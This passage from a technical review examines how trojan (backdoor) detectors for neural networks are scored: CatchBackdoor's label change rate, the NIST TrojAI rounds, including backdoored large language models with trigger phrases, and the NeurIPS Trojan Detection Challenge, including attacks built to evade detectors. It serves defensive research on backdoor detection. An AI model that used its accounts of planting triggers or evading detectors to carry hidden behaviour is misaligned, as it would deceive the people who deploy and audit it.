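| ANP | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 58 of 74 |
| ABS | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 60 of 74 |
| K-Arm | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 67 of 74 |
| TopoTrigger | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 73 of 74 |
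| UNICORN | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 74 of 74 |
| CatchBackdoor | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 74 of 74 |

All nine methods reach the maximum score on BadNets. Over all 74 combinations, this yes-or-no count ranges from 39 to 74, and only the top two methods tie. LCR was needed to rank those two, but the count was enough to show that Neural Cleanse was behind.

Other tests that still used detection rate also found large differences. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detector of the same name, compiles detection rates and false positive rates by attack, mostly from an earlier paper. On one traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse detected 100% of the trojans with patch triggers, 51% of those with filter triggers, and 4% of those with filter triggers that work on only one class. ABS detected 56%, 34% and 13% of the same three kinds. No false positive rate among these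 results was above 5%, so detection rate was still a useful measure for these detectors.

Printing "N" for scores below the threshold removes the kind of information LCR was supposed to preserve, because a reader cannot tell a score of 49% from a score of 2%. For the blending attack known as Poison frogs on LeNet-5, the 2024 table repeats the preprint's 74% for ABS and 93% for CatchBackdoor but replaces its 37% for Neural Cleanse with "N". Jin and colleagues also apply the mark unevenly, since they print three LCRs for ANP that are below the threshold, at 33.4%, 45.6% and 47.8%.

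CatchBackdoor's figures for Poison frogs and ABE are also the same in both versions, although the versions describe different test protocols. The 2024 results for those attacks therefore do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

### What LCR can show

The best argument for label change rate (LCR) comes from an experiment on trigger size. Jin and colleagues planted patch triggers of increasing size in LeNet-5 and measured three detectors with 500 generated inputs each.

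| LCR by trigger size (pixels) | 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 | 13 × 13 | 18 × 18 | 22 × 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatchBackdoor | 87.4% | 78.4% | 65.2% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| K-Arm | 89.6% | 74.4% | 68.0% | N | N | N |
| Neural Cleanse | 80.0% | 63.2% | N | N | N | N |

CatchBackdoor detects the trojan at every trigger size, so its verdicts don't show that its margin above the threshold shrinks from 37 points to six as the trigger grows. A threshold of 60% would miss the two largest triggers, although Jin and colleagues say that the trojan path is independent of trigger size. On AlexNet, a larger network trained on small colour photographs, LCR falls less, from 93.6% to 70.2%. LCR also drops before Neural Cleanse fails on LeNet-5, falling by 17 points between the two smallest triggers while the verdict stays the same.

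Failed attempts at evasion also show up in LCR. Jin and colleagues tested two attacks designed against CatchBackdoor, and all twelve resulting LCRs in the 2024 version are between 85.0% and 88.3%. On AlexNet the scores were 85.3% and 85.0%, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary BadNets patch. The attacks may have weakened the detector without defeating it, although part of the drop could come from using five neurons per layer in these tests instead of three.

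CatchBackdoor and UNICORN, a general framework for trigger inversion, are tied at 74 out of 74, but CatchBackdoor has the higher LCR in 60 combinations. LCR was meant to provide this sort of ranking. The gap is much smaller, though, than the roughly twofold advantage on stealthy attacks claimed in the abstract. On Hidden trigger, for example, UNICORN's LCRs range from 52.0% to 77.6% and CatchBackdoor's from 70.6% to 76.8%.

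### Scoring other detectors by CatchBackdoor's rule

The ranking may be unfair because LCR doesn't reflect every detector's verdict. CatchBackdoor generates inputs and flags a model that gives more than half of them the same label, so a high LCR means a confident verdict. Neural Cleanse decides by the size of its patterns, not by how often they change the label.

Its search aims for a success rate above 99% for every label, attacked or not, so an LCR computed from the finished patterns should be near 99% for trojaned and clean models alike. The 37% in the preprint must come from some other procedure, perhaps one that limited the pattern's size or stopped the search early. But Jin and colleagues write that they used the settings recommended for each baseline, which makes the low score harder to explain.

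In the experiment on trigger size, Jin and colleagues count an LCR below 50% as a missed trojan for every detector. A detector could fall below 50% and still flag the model correctly by its own rule, so an "N" beside Neural Cleanse doesn't necessarily mean that Neural Cleanse would have judged the model clean.

The mismatch can also go the other way, with a high LCR and a low detection rate. TND has an LCR of 89.5% on AlexNet and 88.3% on another photograph classifier when the trojan is a BadNets patch. In results compiled by Popovic and colleagues, the version of TND that needs no clean images detected none of the trojans with patch triggers in a third architecture trained on the same photographs. The models and possibly the settings differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that a high LCR in one test is a poor guide to a detector's verdicts in another.

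LCR is calculated from generated inputs, which some detectors don't produce. ANP, as Popovic and colleagues describe it, disturbs the model's neurons instead of its images, so it is unclear what its LCR in the 2024 comparison refers to. LCR is undefined for weight analysis, which judges a model from statistics of its parameters. Popovic and colleagues report that the highest-scoring entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge was a classifier trained on the parameters of 1,000 example models. It gives each model a suspicion score, which is enough to calculate a detection rate or a ROC-AUC.

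LCR also doesn't help when a weight-based detector reaches a 100% detection rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for an unusually large value in a statistic of the weights, and it flagged every trojaned model in the paper. A test on different clean models was more informative. Two of the six scored 5% and 6% above the threshold because their makers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 trojaned models in that run. The false positive rate and the distance from the threshold revealed the problem, and neither measure requires the detector to generate an input.

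### Clean models also change their labels

An adversarial perturbation is a calculated change to an image, often too faint to notice, that makes a clean model misclassify it. Methods for calculating these changes commonly follow the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, and CatchBackdoor also uses gradients to make a separate pattern for each seed. A high LCR could therefore mean that the detector has found the trojan, or only that it is good at fooling networks. Measuring the same detector's LCR on clean models can help distinguish the two.

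Jin and colleagues provide that control for CatchBackdoor, whose scores on clean models stay below 50%, but not for the eight baselines. To see why this matters, suppose that detector C in the earlier example scores between 60% and 80% on clean models, while D scores between 10% and 30%. C still has the higher mean LCR on trojaned models, but at the 50% threshold it also flags every clean model, while D makes no errors. Raising C's threshold to about 85% would fix this, but the gap between its clean and trojaned models would still be eight points, compared with 24 for D.

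DeBackdoor provides real figures of this kind, because it also decides by a success rate. It searches for the trigger that works best and flags the model if a smoothed version of the ASR is above 95%. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, clean digit classifiers had a mean score of 48.1% when DeBackdoor searched over ways of bending the image, but 16.0% when it searched only over faint noise. A clean model's score depends heavily on which changes the detector may make, so detectors that search over different changes need separate baselines.

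The scores of trojaned models vary as well. For traffic-sign models with a faint-noise trojan that sends each class to a different label, the mean score was 59.3%, compared with 10.2% for clean models. Popovic and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for this group, so the scores ranked trojaned models above clean ones perfectly. Yet the 95% threshold would miss at least a third of the trojaned models, because with a mean of 59.3%, at most about 62% of them can score above 95%.

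If the search allows very strong triggers, the difference between clean and trojaned models can disappear. A 10 by 10 pixel patch is large enough to redraw a digit in a 28 by 28 image. Popovic and colleagues found that success rates on clean models approach 100% with triggers this powerful, because the patch is in effect a new digit. Many of these patches made other digits look like an 8. An LCR near 100% would then be an accurate measure of label changes but not evidence of a trojan.

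Another check is to compare LCR with the real trigger's ASR. LCR is higher in one of the preprint's ten combinations and in one of the twelve 2024 results for attacks designed against CatchBackdoor. In the 2024 case, LCR is 85.1% and ASR is 84.6%, a difference well within sampling error for 1,000 generated inputs. But the definition of LCR also allows it to exceed ASR, because the generated patterns are fitted to individual images and the attacker's trigger may not be. For the same reason, LCR is weaker evidence of a recovered trigger than REASR, which is measured with a single reconstructed trigger on fresh images.

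### Five hundred inputs are still one model

LCR looks precise because each model contributes hundreds of inputs. If a model's true LCR is 80%, the LCR measured on 500 independent inputs will usually be within about 3.5 points of that. This margin covers only the uncertainty about one model and leaves out the differences between models, which matter for predicting how a detector will do on the next one.

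Detector D was scored on ten models, with 500 inputs per model. Treating the 5,000 inputs as independent gives a mean LCR of 62% with a margin of about 1.3 points either way. Treating the ten models as the sample gives a margin of about 3.7 points, almost three times as wide. More inputs per model would shrink the first margin but leave the second nearly unchanged. D's detection rate is still calculated from ten models, however many inputs each one has.

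Jin and colleagues say their main comparison used 50 trojaned models, ten at each of five poisoning rates, with 500 generated inputs per model and results averaged over three runs. The published percentages do not look like such averages. All but six of the 542 LCRs are exact multiples of 0.2, the step size for a single batch of 500 inputs. Averages over 50 models, or even over three runs, would end in an odd digit at least half the time. Each figure may therefore describe one model, or Jin and colleagues may have combined their results in a way they do not explain.

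If each figure comes from one model, many of the differences are too small to rank the detectors. For BadNets on LeNet-1, another digit classifier, K-Arm scores 92.0%, UNICORN 91.2% and CatchBackdoor 91.0%. With 500 inputs each, two equally good detectors would often differ by more than one percentage point through sampling alone.

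## TrojAI: scoring detectors on hidden models

Jin and colleagues trained the models, ran all nine detectors and chose the measure themselves. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST trained the models, outside research teams wrote the detectors, and NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Each detector gave a probability that a model was trojaned. NIST scored these probabilities, at first by cross-entropy and later mainly by ROC-AUC, instead of ranking teams by detection rate.

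### Hidden models and sealed detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and extended it in 2022. Reese and colleagues describe a series of rounds, most of which split the models into three sets. NIST published the training set with its ground truth so that teams could develop detectors. NIST kept the test set on its server and scored submissions there. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts.

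A team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. NIST's system copied the file to a virtual machine with no network connection, ran it on the test models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. The programme wanted detectors that work unattended, so it didn't send teams the test models, because people could then have solved cases by hand. This meant a lot of extra software engineering for the teams.

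NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 datasets, the last from December 2024. The early ones contain image classifiers. Models for language tasks followed in 2021, object detectors and malware detectors in 2022, simulated agents in 2023 and large language models in 2024. The largest models had 9 billion parameters. As the models grew, NIST released fewer of them for training.

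| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment classifiers, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | none |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
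| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

Reese and colleagues say the cuts were deliberate. A detector trained on 1,000 labelled examples may learn features specific to one pool, and a real user would rarely have that many. The language model rounds had no holdout set, so they lacked the check on repeated attempts.

### Cross-entropy and the Round 1 criterion

Let $y_i$ be 1 if model $i$ is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and let $p_i$ be the detector's probability that it is trojaned. Over $N$ models, the cross-entropy is

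$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each model, so the score for that model is minus the logarithm of the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better.

| Confidence in the verdict | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the verdict is right | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
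| Cost if the verdict is wrong | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

This measure has some advantages over counting detections. It includes results on clean models, so a program that answers 0.99 for every model in a half-trojaned pool gets a poor score of 2.31. Nobody has to choose a threshold. The measure also rewards accurate probabilities. If 80% of the models that produce the same evidence in a detector are trojaned, its average loss on them is lowest when it answers 0.8.

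To complete Round 1, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the $\ln 2$ (0.693) it would get by always answering 0.5. A detector with the same confidence in every verdict had to be right at least about 89% of the time to meet this criterion.

On 3 August 2020, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* announced that teams had met the criterion. It gave the holdout results for all five submissions that had met it on the test set.

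| Team | Cross-entropy | 95% interval | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.2248 | ± 0.098 | 0.9708 |
| IceTorch (second submission) | 0.2331 | ± 0.083 | 0.9688 |
| Perspecta | 0.2811 | ± 0.117 | 0.9200 |
| trojaicy | 0.3994 | ± 0.123 | 0.8950 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.4138 | ± 0.127 | 0.8946 |

The last two submissions missed the criterion on the holdout set. NIST still concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted the test set, because several had beaten the criterion again on new models. If NIST's figure for the interval is the distance from the score to each end, only IceTorch's two submissions were clearly below 0.3465, and the other three could have been on either side. Performance would also be expected to drop somewhat without any overfitting, because NIST had selected these submissions for their good test scores, and some of those scores were probably lucky.

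If half of the 100 holdout models were trojaned, there were 2,500 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. IceTorch's ROC-AUC of 0.9708 would then mean that it ranked 73 of those pairs incorrectly. The last two teams' scores differ by one pair.

### What clipping did to the score

Suppose a detector gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 models, always with a confidence of 0.99. Each of its ten errors has a loss of 4.61, and its cross-entropy, the average loss over all 100 models, is 0.470, which fails the Round 1 criterion. Its developers then add one line of code that limits every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9. The loss on each error falls to 2.30, the loss on each correct answer rises slightly, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.325. The detector now passes, although its 100 verdicts are the same.

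According to Reese and colleagues, teams quickly found this trick, called clipping. They also spent considerable time on calibration, which means adjusting a detector's probabilities to match how often it is right. The early detectors' verdicts were often better than their probabilities, so calibration was an easier way to climb the leaderboard than improving detection.

That work had some use. A detector that reports 99% confidence but is wrong one time in ten will mislead its users, and cross-entropy penalises it for that. But a calibration fitted to TrojAI's pools would not be accurate outside them, because about half of TrojAI's models were trojaned. If only 1% of the models a user downloads are trojaned, and the detector is otherwise unchanged, a probability of 0.9 that was correct for a half-trojaned pool should become about 0.08.

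### The move to ROC-AUC

Calibration was one reason the programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC as its main measure. The other, Reese and colleagues write, was that ROC-AUC better summarises how well a detector separates trojaned from clean models. Cross-entropy stayed on the leaderboard. NIST's *Results*, a page of the leaderboard's documentation, describes a table that lists each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with its ROC-AUC.

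A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the image round of August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times what it would have scored by always answering 0.5. To average 6.19, it must have given at least one wrong answer, and probably many, with a confidence of about 0.998 or more. In the language model round of April 2024, two detectors ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, for a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but gave their answers with too little confidence. Their cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32 were worse than IceTorch's 0.2248 in Round 1.

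Besides leaving the threshold open, ROC-AUC averages over all false positive rates, including those no user would accept. Suppose that detectors E and F each examine 100 trojaned and 100 clean models:

| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking errors | 5 trojaned models score below every clean one | 5 clean models score above every trojaned one |
| ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate with no false alarms | 95% | 0% |
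| Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | 95% | 100% |

If someone screens 10,000 downloaded models, of which 100 are trojaned, E can catch 95 of the trojaned models with no false alarms. F can't catch any without also flagging about 495 clean models, so at most 17% of its alarms would be true. Unlike ROC-AUC, a detection rate at a stated low false positive rate would distinguish E from F.

ROC-AUC also reached its maximum of 1.0 for four teams in the April 2024 language model round. The test set had only 12 models, which makes at most 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so good detectors had little room to score lower.

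### Overfitting to a pool and to a round

A team that submits every 12 hours can learn about the hidden test set by changing its detector, watching the score and keeping whatever helps. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". To check for it, the evaluators ran submissions to Round 4, the image round of February 2021, on all three sets, which had 1,007 training, 288 test and 288 holdout models. A detector that had memorised the training models would do much better on those than on the other two sets, while one tuned to the leaderboard would do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

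Three early submissions from a team of Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers had very good cross-entropy on the training models but poor cross-entropy on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's criterion. The last submission from a team led by the research institute SRI showed the same change. Scores on the test set were not significantly better than those on the holdout set.

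That is good evidence against heavy tuning to the leaderboard, but small effects could have gone undetected. If the costs varied about as much as in Round 1, the 95% interval for a score on 288 models would extend roughly 0.05 to 0.075 either side of it. The programme's work on ensembles also gives some reason for caution. Combining several detectors improved test scores, but the gains did not hold up as well on holdout data.

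The evaluators also tested for what they call over-specialisation by running the detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two.

| Detectors written for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | good | some success | poor |
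| December 2020 | ARM and UC San Diego | poor | good | poor |
| December 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | good for several versions | good | poor |
| February 2021 | SRI | poor | poor | good |
| February 2021 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | good for some versions | fair | good |

Reese and colleagues count the Perspecta team's progress as a success because its later detectors worked on more of the rounds. But the team had already seen the older rounds when it wrote those detectors. Its results on rounds that came after a detector was written are a fairer guide to how a detector will do on unfamiliar trojans, and no detector from either of the first two rounds did well on the February 2021 round. All three rounds were image classification, so the task changed little.

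A separate analysis found that many detectors coped with new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to NIST's training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An unusual learning rate also caused the false alarms on clean fine-tuned models described earlier. Testing on holdout models cannot reveal this weakness if NIST trains them the same way as the test models.

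### Trojans that often fail

An attacker may not need a trojan as reliable as those in NIST's pools. If a trojan works 30% of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker trojan also needs fewer poisoned training examples and might leave fainter traces for a detector to find.

To test this, the evaluators went back to models that NIST had rejected. In the question-answering round of August 2023, NIST accepted a trojaned model only if its F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the intended ones, was above 0.75 both on normal questions and on questions with the trigger. The evaluators collected models that passed on normal questions but failed on questions with the trigger, where most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none scored above 0.6. They then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models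 and on the clean models from the original test set.

Most submissions did slightly worse, but the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. A detector's original score was not strongly linked to the size of its fall, so the best detectors' high scores had not come from specialising in reliable trojans. In this round, at least, a trojan that failed more often than it worked could be nearly as easy to detect as a reliable one.

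In the language model round of April 2024, a trojaned model entered the pool only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also ran each team's best submission on 12 models, chosen from 40 others, in which every trigger fell short of that rate. The four detectors that had tied at a ROC-AUC of 1.0 now got different scores, and the worst dropped to roughly 0.5, the level of random guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the four with confidence, but a detector that remained nearly perfect on weaker trojans would hardly ever score close to 0.5, even on a set this small.

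How NIST planted the trojans may explain the contrast. In the April 2024 round, a trigger phrase produced a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. Given only "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words, because it had seen the phrase so often during poisoning. Of the two detectors with published scores of 1.00, SRI's looks for such memorised sequences by measuring how much the first few words raise the probability of the words that follow, and BAIT reconstructs the attacker's response. Models with less reliable trojans had presumably memorised these phrases less firmly, which would remove what such detectors look for.

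Reese and colleagues conclude that the trojans in that round were too easy to find, and describe how NIST changed the next round, in October 2024. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it changed the meaning of the model's response instead of producing a fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly, then shifted to advertising an invented product, with the advertisement adapted to the question.

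### Natural trojans in clean models

Clean models can pick up exploitable flaws from their training data, called natural trojans. These blur the distinction between clean and trojaned models, which every detection rate and ROC-AUC depends on. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to treat a soccer field in an aerial photograph as a sign of a school, because schools in its training data often have one and military bases rarely do. An army that knew this could keep the model from recognizing its base by building a soccer field there.

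The label given to models with natural trojans can reverse a ranking of detectors. Imagine 50 models with planted trojans and 50 without, where ten of the second group have a natural trojan that an attacker could use. One detector flags only the 50 planted trojans. Another flags those 50 and the ten natural ones. By TrojAI's labels, both have a detection rate of 100%, but the second has a false positive rate of 20%. If "trojaned" meant "exploitable", the second detector would make no errors and the first would have a detection rate of 83%.

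The evaluators searched for image patches that fooled models from the September 2022 image round, to check whether natural trojans had distorted TrojAI's own scores. They found effective patches for both clean and trojaned models. The planted triggers were nearly always reliable, but no patch that resembled them and shared a source or target label with one succeeded more than 80% of the time. The patches also had to be carefully optimised to work at all. Reese and colleagues conclude that the planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that the clean and trojaned labels are still valid.

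That conclusion depends on the planted trojans being so reliable. A trojan with an ASR of 30%, like many of those in the question-answering experiment, would be weaker than the strongest natural ones, so the two could not be distinguished by success rate alone. Some detectors therefore use other evidence. Purdue's Ex-Ray takes a trigger that another detector has reconstructed and checks which neurons the trigger relies on. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of two classes, make the model swap its answers too. If the trigger works through largely the same neurons, it exploits an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

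The evaluators also tried to measure natural vulnerability without a trigger. They trained a clean model on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. For each kind, they compared the model's error rate $p$ on $n$ images taken under one condition with its error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images taken under another:

$$z = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

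Here $p^*$ is the error rate on both groups combined. A $z$ above 2 or below −2 would normally count as a real difference. For military facilities, $z$ was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock compared with the rest, and −15.5 for a band of five neighbouring map zones.

These are the largest values from a search over many time windows and groups of zones, so they are somewhat exaggerated, but differences this large are not due to chance. It is less clear whether they are vulnerabilities. The method assumes that time and place vary independently, but a satellite may pass over a region at about the same hour each day, so both results could reflect one group of sites on which the model does unusually well or badly. They may also be hard to exploit, because an army can't move a base to another map zone the way it can build a soccer field. Reese and colleagues leave testing whether models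 with high scores of this kind trigger more false alarms to future work.

There is even less evidence for language models. The programme's study of natural trojans in these models examined how the models distribute attention over the words of a prompt, but it used planted trojans, so it gives no estimate of how common natural ones are.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion as models grew

Teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. For weight analysis, they typically trained a classifier on models known to be clean or trojaned. The classifier learned which parameter statistics, such as each layer's mean, spread and largest singular values, suggest a trojan. Trigger inversion needs fewer examples but much more computation for each model. The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in their summaries of the later rounds.

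| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
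| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew, but the table gives that judgment limited support. Weight analysis matched or beat trigger inversion in most rounds where both have a score. The perfect scores for simulated agents also come from SRI. Its published method for such agents measures how sensitive their decisions are to each part of what they observe and, according to the final report, does not explicitly invert a trigger.

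Trigger inversion had its clearest win in the object detection round of February 2023, where Purdue's ODSCAN scored 0.93. Searching an object detector for a trigger is slow because an image contains many objects and a trigger could affect any of them. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar programs needed 50 hours per model on average, but the earlier object detection round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN starts with all the candidate objects, drops those that respond weakly after a few steps, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

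There is good reason to expect weight analysis to struggle with large models. Learning a trojan requires large changes to some of a small model's parameters, while in a large model the change can be spread over many parameters, each of which barely moves. In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as models got bigger. Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because larger models also yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. TrojAI was releasing fewer examples at the same time, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of scarce training data in its rounds.

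Model size doesn't explain every low score either, since both approaches did poorly on network traffic, where the models were fairly small image classifiers. How NIST made the models also mattered. When it trained them from scratch, the models' parameters differed widely even without a trojan, which made weight analysis harder. When it fine-tuned copies of one public model, as it did for all the language model rounds, a detector could subtract the original model's parameters and inspect what had changed.

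NIST warns on the leaderboard that its cross-entropy scores are "only indicative of trojan detector performance on the specific dataset" and do not measure a detector's general quality. The same caution applies to ROC-AUC. A linear classifier trained on the models' parameters scored 0.96 in the first object detection round, which had two architectures and one source dataset. In the second round, held six months later with more architectures and source datasets, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

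## The Trojan Detection Challenge: from flagging models to recovering triggers

A TrojAI detector returned one number per model, the probability that the model was trojaned. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, began with the same task in 2022, but participants could also compete to identify the target label and locate the trigger. In 2023 the organisers instead told participants that the model was trojaned, gave them the outputs the attacker wanted and asked them to find the triggers.

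### The 2022 pool and its scores

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) tested how hard it is to detect hidden behaviour when someone has tried to conceal it. For the detection track, Mazeika and colleagues trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. The classifiers were split evenly among four tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), and small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100). Half the trojans were triggered by a patch and half by a pattern blended into the whole image. Mazeika and colleagues modified both kinds of attack to make the trojans harder to find.

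Participants knew which of the 1,000 training networks were trojaned. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, they could submit predictions on the validation set five times a day, but on the test set only five times in total. This left much less room to tune a detector to the test models than TrojAI's 12-hour cycle did.

The table compares the best entry for each task with three older detectors that the organisers ran as baselines. MNTD is a classifier that learns to recognise trojaned networks from their outputs on specially chosen inputs. All scores are percentages.

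| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag trojaned networks | ROC-AUC | 73.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 99.98 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7 | 28.6 | 41.6 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap (IoU) | 6.6 | 5.5 | – | 28.4 |
| Flag trojaned networks, final round | ROC-AUC | 60.3 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 100.00 |

Neural Cleanse and ABS had scored close to 100% in their original tests, but they scored far below the maximum on this pool. ROC-AUC could rank them and separate them from the winners, and failed only to separate the top two entries from each other.

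A ROC-AUC this high does settle one thing that lower scores leave open. The *Tracks* page lists a secondary measure, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the trojaned networks. If that rate is $f$, the ROC curve stays below 95% over a stretch of width $f$, so the missing area is at least $0.05f$:

$$f \le \frac{1-\text{ROC-AUC}}{0.05}$$

For the winner, $f$ is at most 0.4%, or two of the 500 clean networks. For the third-placed team, whose ROC-AUC is 99.5%, $f$ is at most 10%. The two entries could therefore differ greatly in practice, even though their scores are half a point apart.

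In another track, participants built trojaned digit classifiers designed to evade existing detectors, and the final round used 1,000 new networks, half of which contained trojans of this kind. MNTD and ABS did no better than chance on them, but two teams reached 100%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. The harder pool lowered the scores of old detectors, but new ones soon reached the maximum ROC-AUC.

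### Naming the label and locating the trigger

In the two further tasks, participants knew that all the networks were trojaned. The best teams found naming the target label barely harder than detection. The winner named it correctly for 98.6% of the 1,000 test networks, where random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, averaged over the four classification tasks. The runner-up scored 96.2%. That is 24 more errors, too many to attribute to chance, so accuracy could still rank the top two teams even though it was close to its maximum.

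Locating the trigger was much harder. Participants predicted which pixels the patch covered, and the organisers scored the prediction by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the predicted and the true patch}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

IoU is a strict measure. If the true trigger is a square of 6 by 6 pixels and the prediction is the same square shifted two pixels right and two down, the squares share 16 pixels and together cover 56. The IoU is then 29%, about the winner's average. That average could also come from a program that is exactly right on 28% of networks and entirely wrong on the rest. But Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning predictions overlapped the true trigger most of the time, which fits partial overlap on many networks better.

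A recovered trigger can be in the wrong location and still work, because planting one trigger can make a network respond to others that nobody intended. Neural Cleanse found such a trigger in a face model, away from the planted square. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by training their networks to behave normally when a trigger did not exactly match the planted one. Low IoU is therefore better evidence of a failed search on their networks than on others.

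### Linear weight classification

A team called Exness won the detection track. For three of the four kinds of network, it did well by fitting simple regression models to simple statistics of each layer's parameters. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the parameters themselves. It treats each network as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, one for each parameter, and looks for a flat boundary between the trojaned networks and the clean ones. This only works for networks with the same architecture, where every parameter in one network has a counterpart in the others.

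A network stores its parameters in blocks called tensors, such as the weights of one layer. Some tensors have 64 values and others have 20 million, and the largest could outweigh a small one that carries more information. So the program fits a separate classifier to each tensor, measures the classifier's ROC-AUC on networks left out of the fitting, and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers score highest.

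If the networks all started as copies of one public model, the program subtracts that model's values, leaving only what the later training changed, and divides each tensor by its standard deviation:

$$T \leftarrow T - T_{\text{ref}}, \qquad T \leftarrow \frac{T}{\text{standard deviation of } T}$$

Subtraction matters because the division that follows then puts the training changes, rather than the original weights, on a common scale. Subtraction alone would not help a linear classifier, because it moves every point by the same amount.

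Networks trained from separate random weights have their hidden neurons in arbitrary order. Two of them can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the weight in position 500 of one is unrelated to the weight in position 500 of the other. To make the networks comparable, the program can sort the values in each tensor, though this discards each weight's original position. For example, (0.9, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9), and position 500 holds the 500th smallest weight in every network.

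The program then tests every remaining weight as if it were a detector by itself. For the weight in position $k$ it calculates

$$\sigma_k = |\text{ROC-AUC}_k - 0.5|$$

and keeps the 1,000 weights with the largest values. A weight that is usually lower in trojaned networks is as useful as one that is usually higher, which is why only the distance from 0.5 counts. Finally, the program fits a logistic regression to these 1,000 values $x$:

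$$P(\text{trojaned}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}$$

With millions of weights to choose from and at most a few hundred networks, some weights will separate trojaned networks from clean ones by chance. A detector's score is therefore informative only on networks outside its training data.

Huster and colleagues did not have the true labels of the contest's test set, so they used the 1,000 training networks, 250 for each task, and repeatedly held out 10% for scoring.

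| Contest networks | ROC-AUC without sorting | ROC-AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
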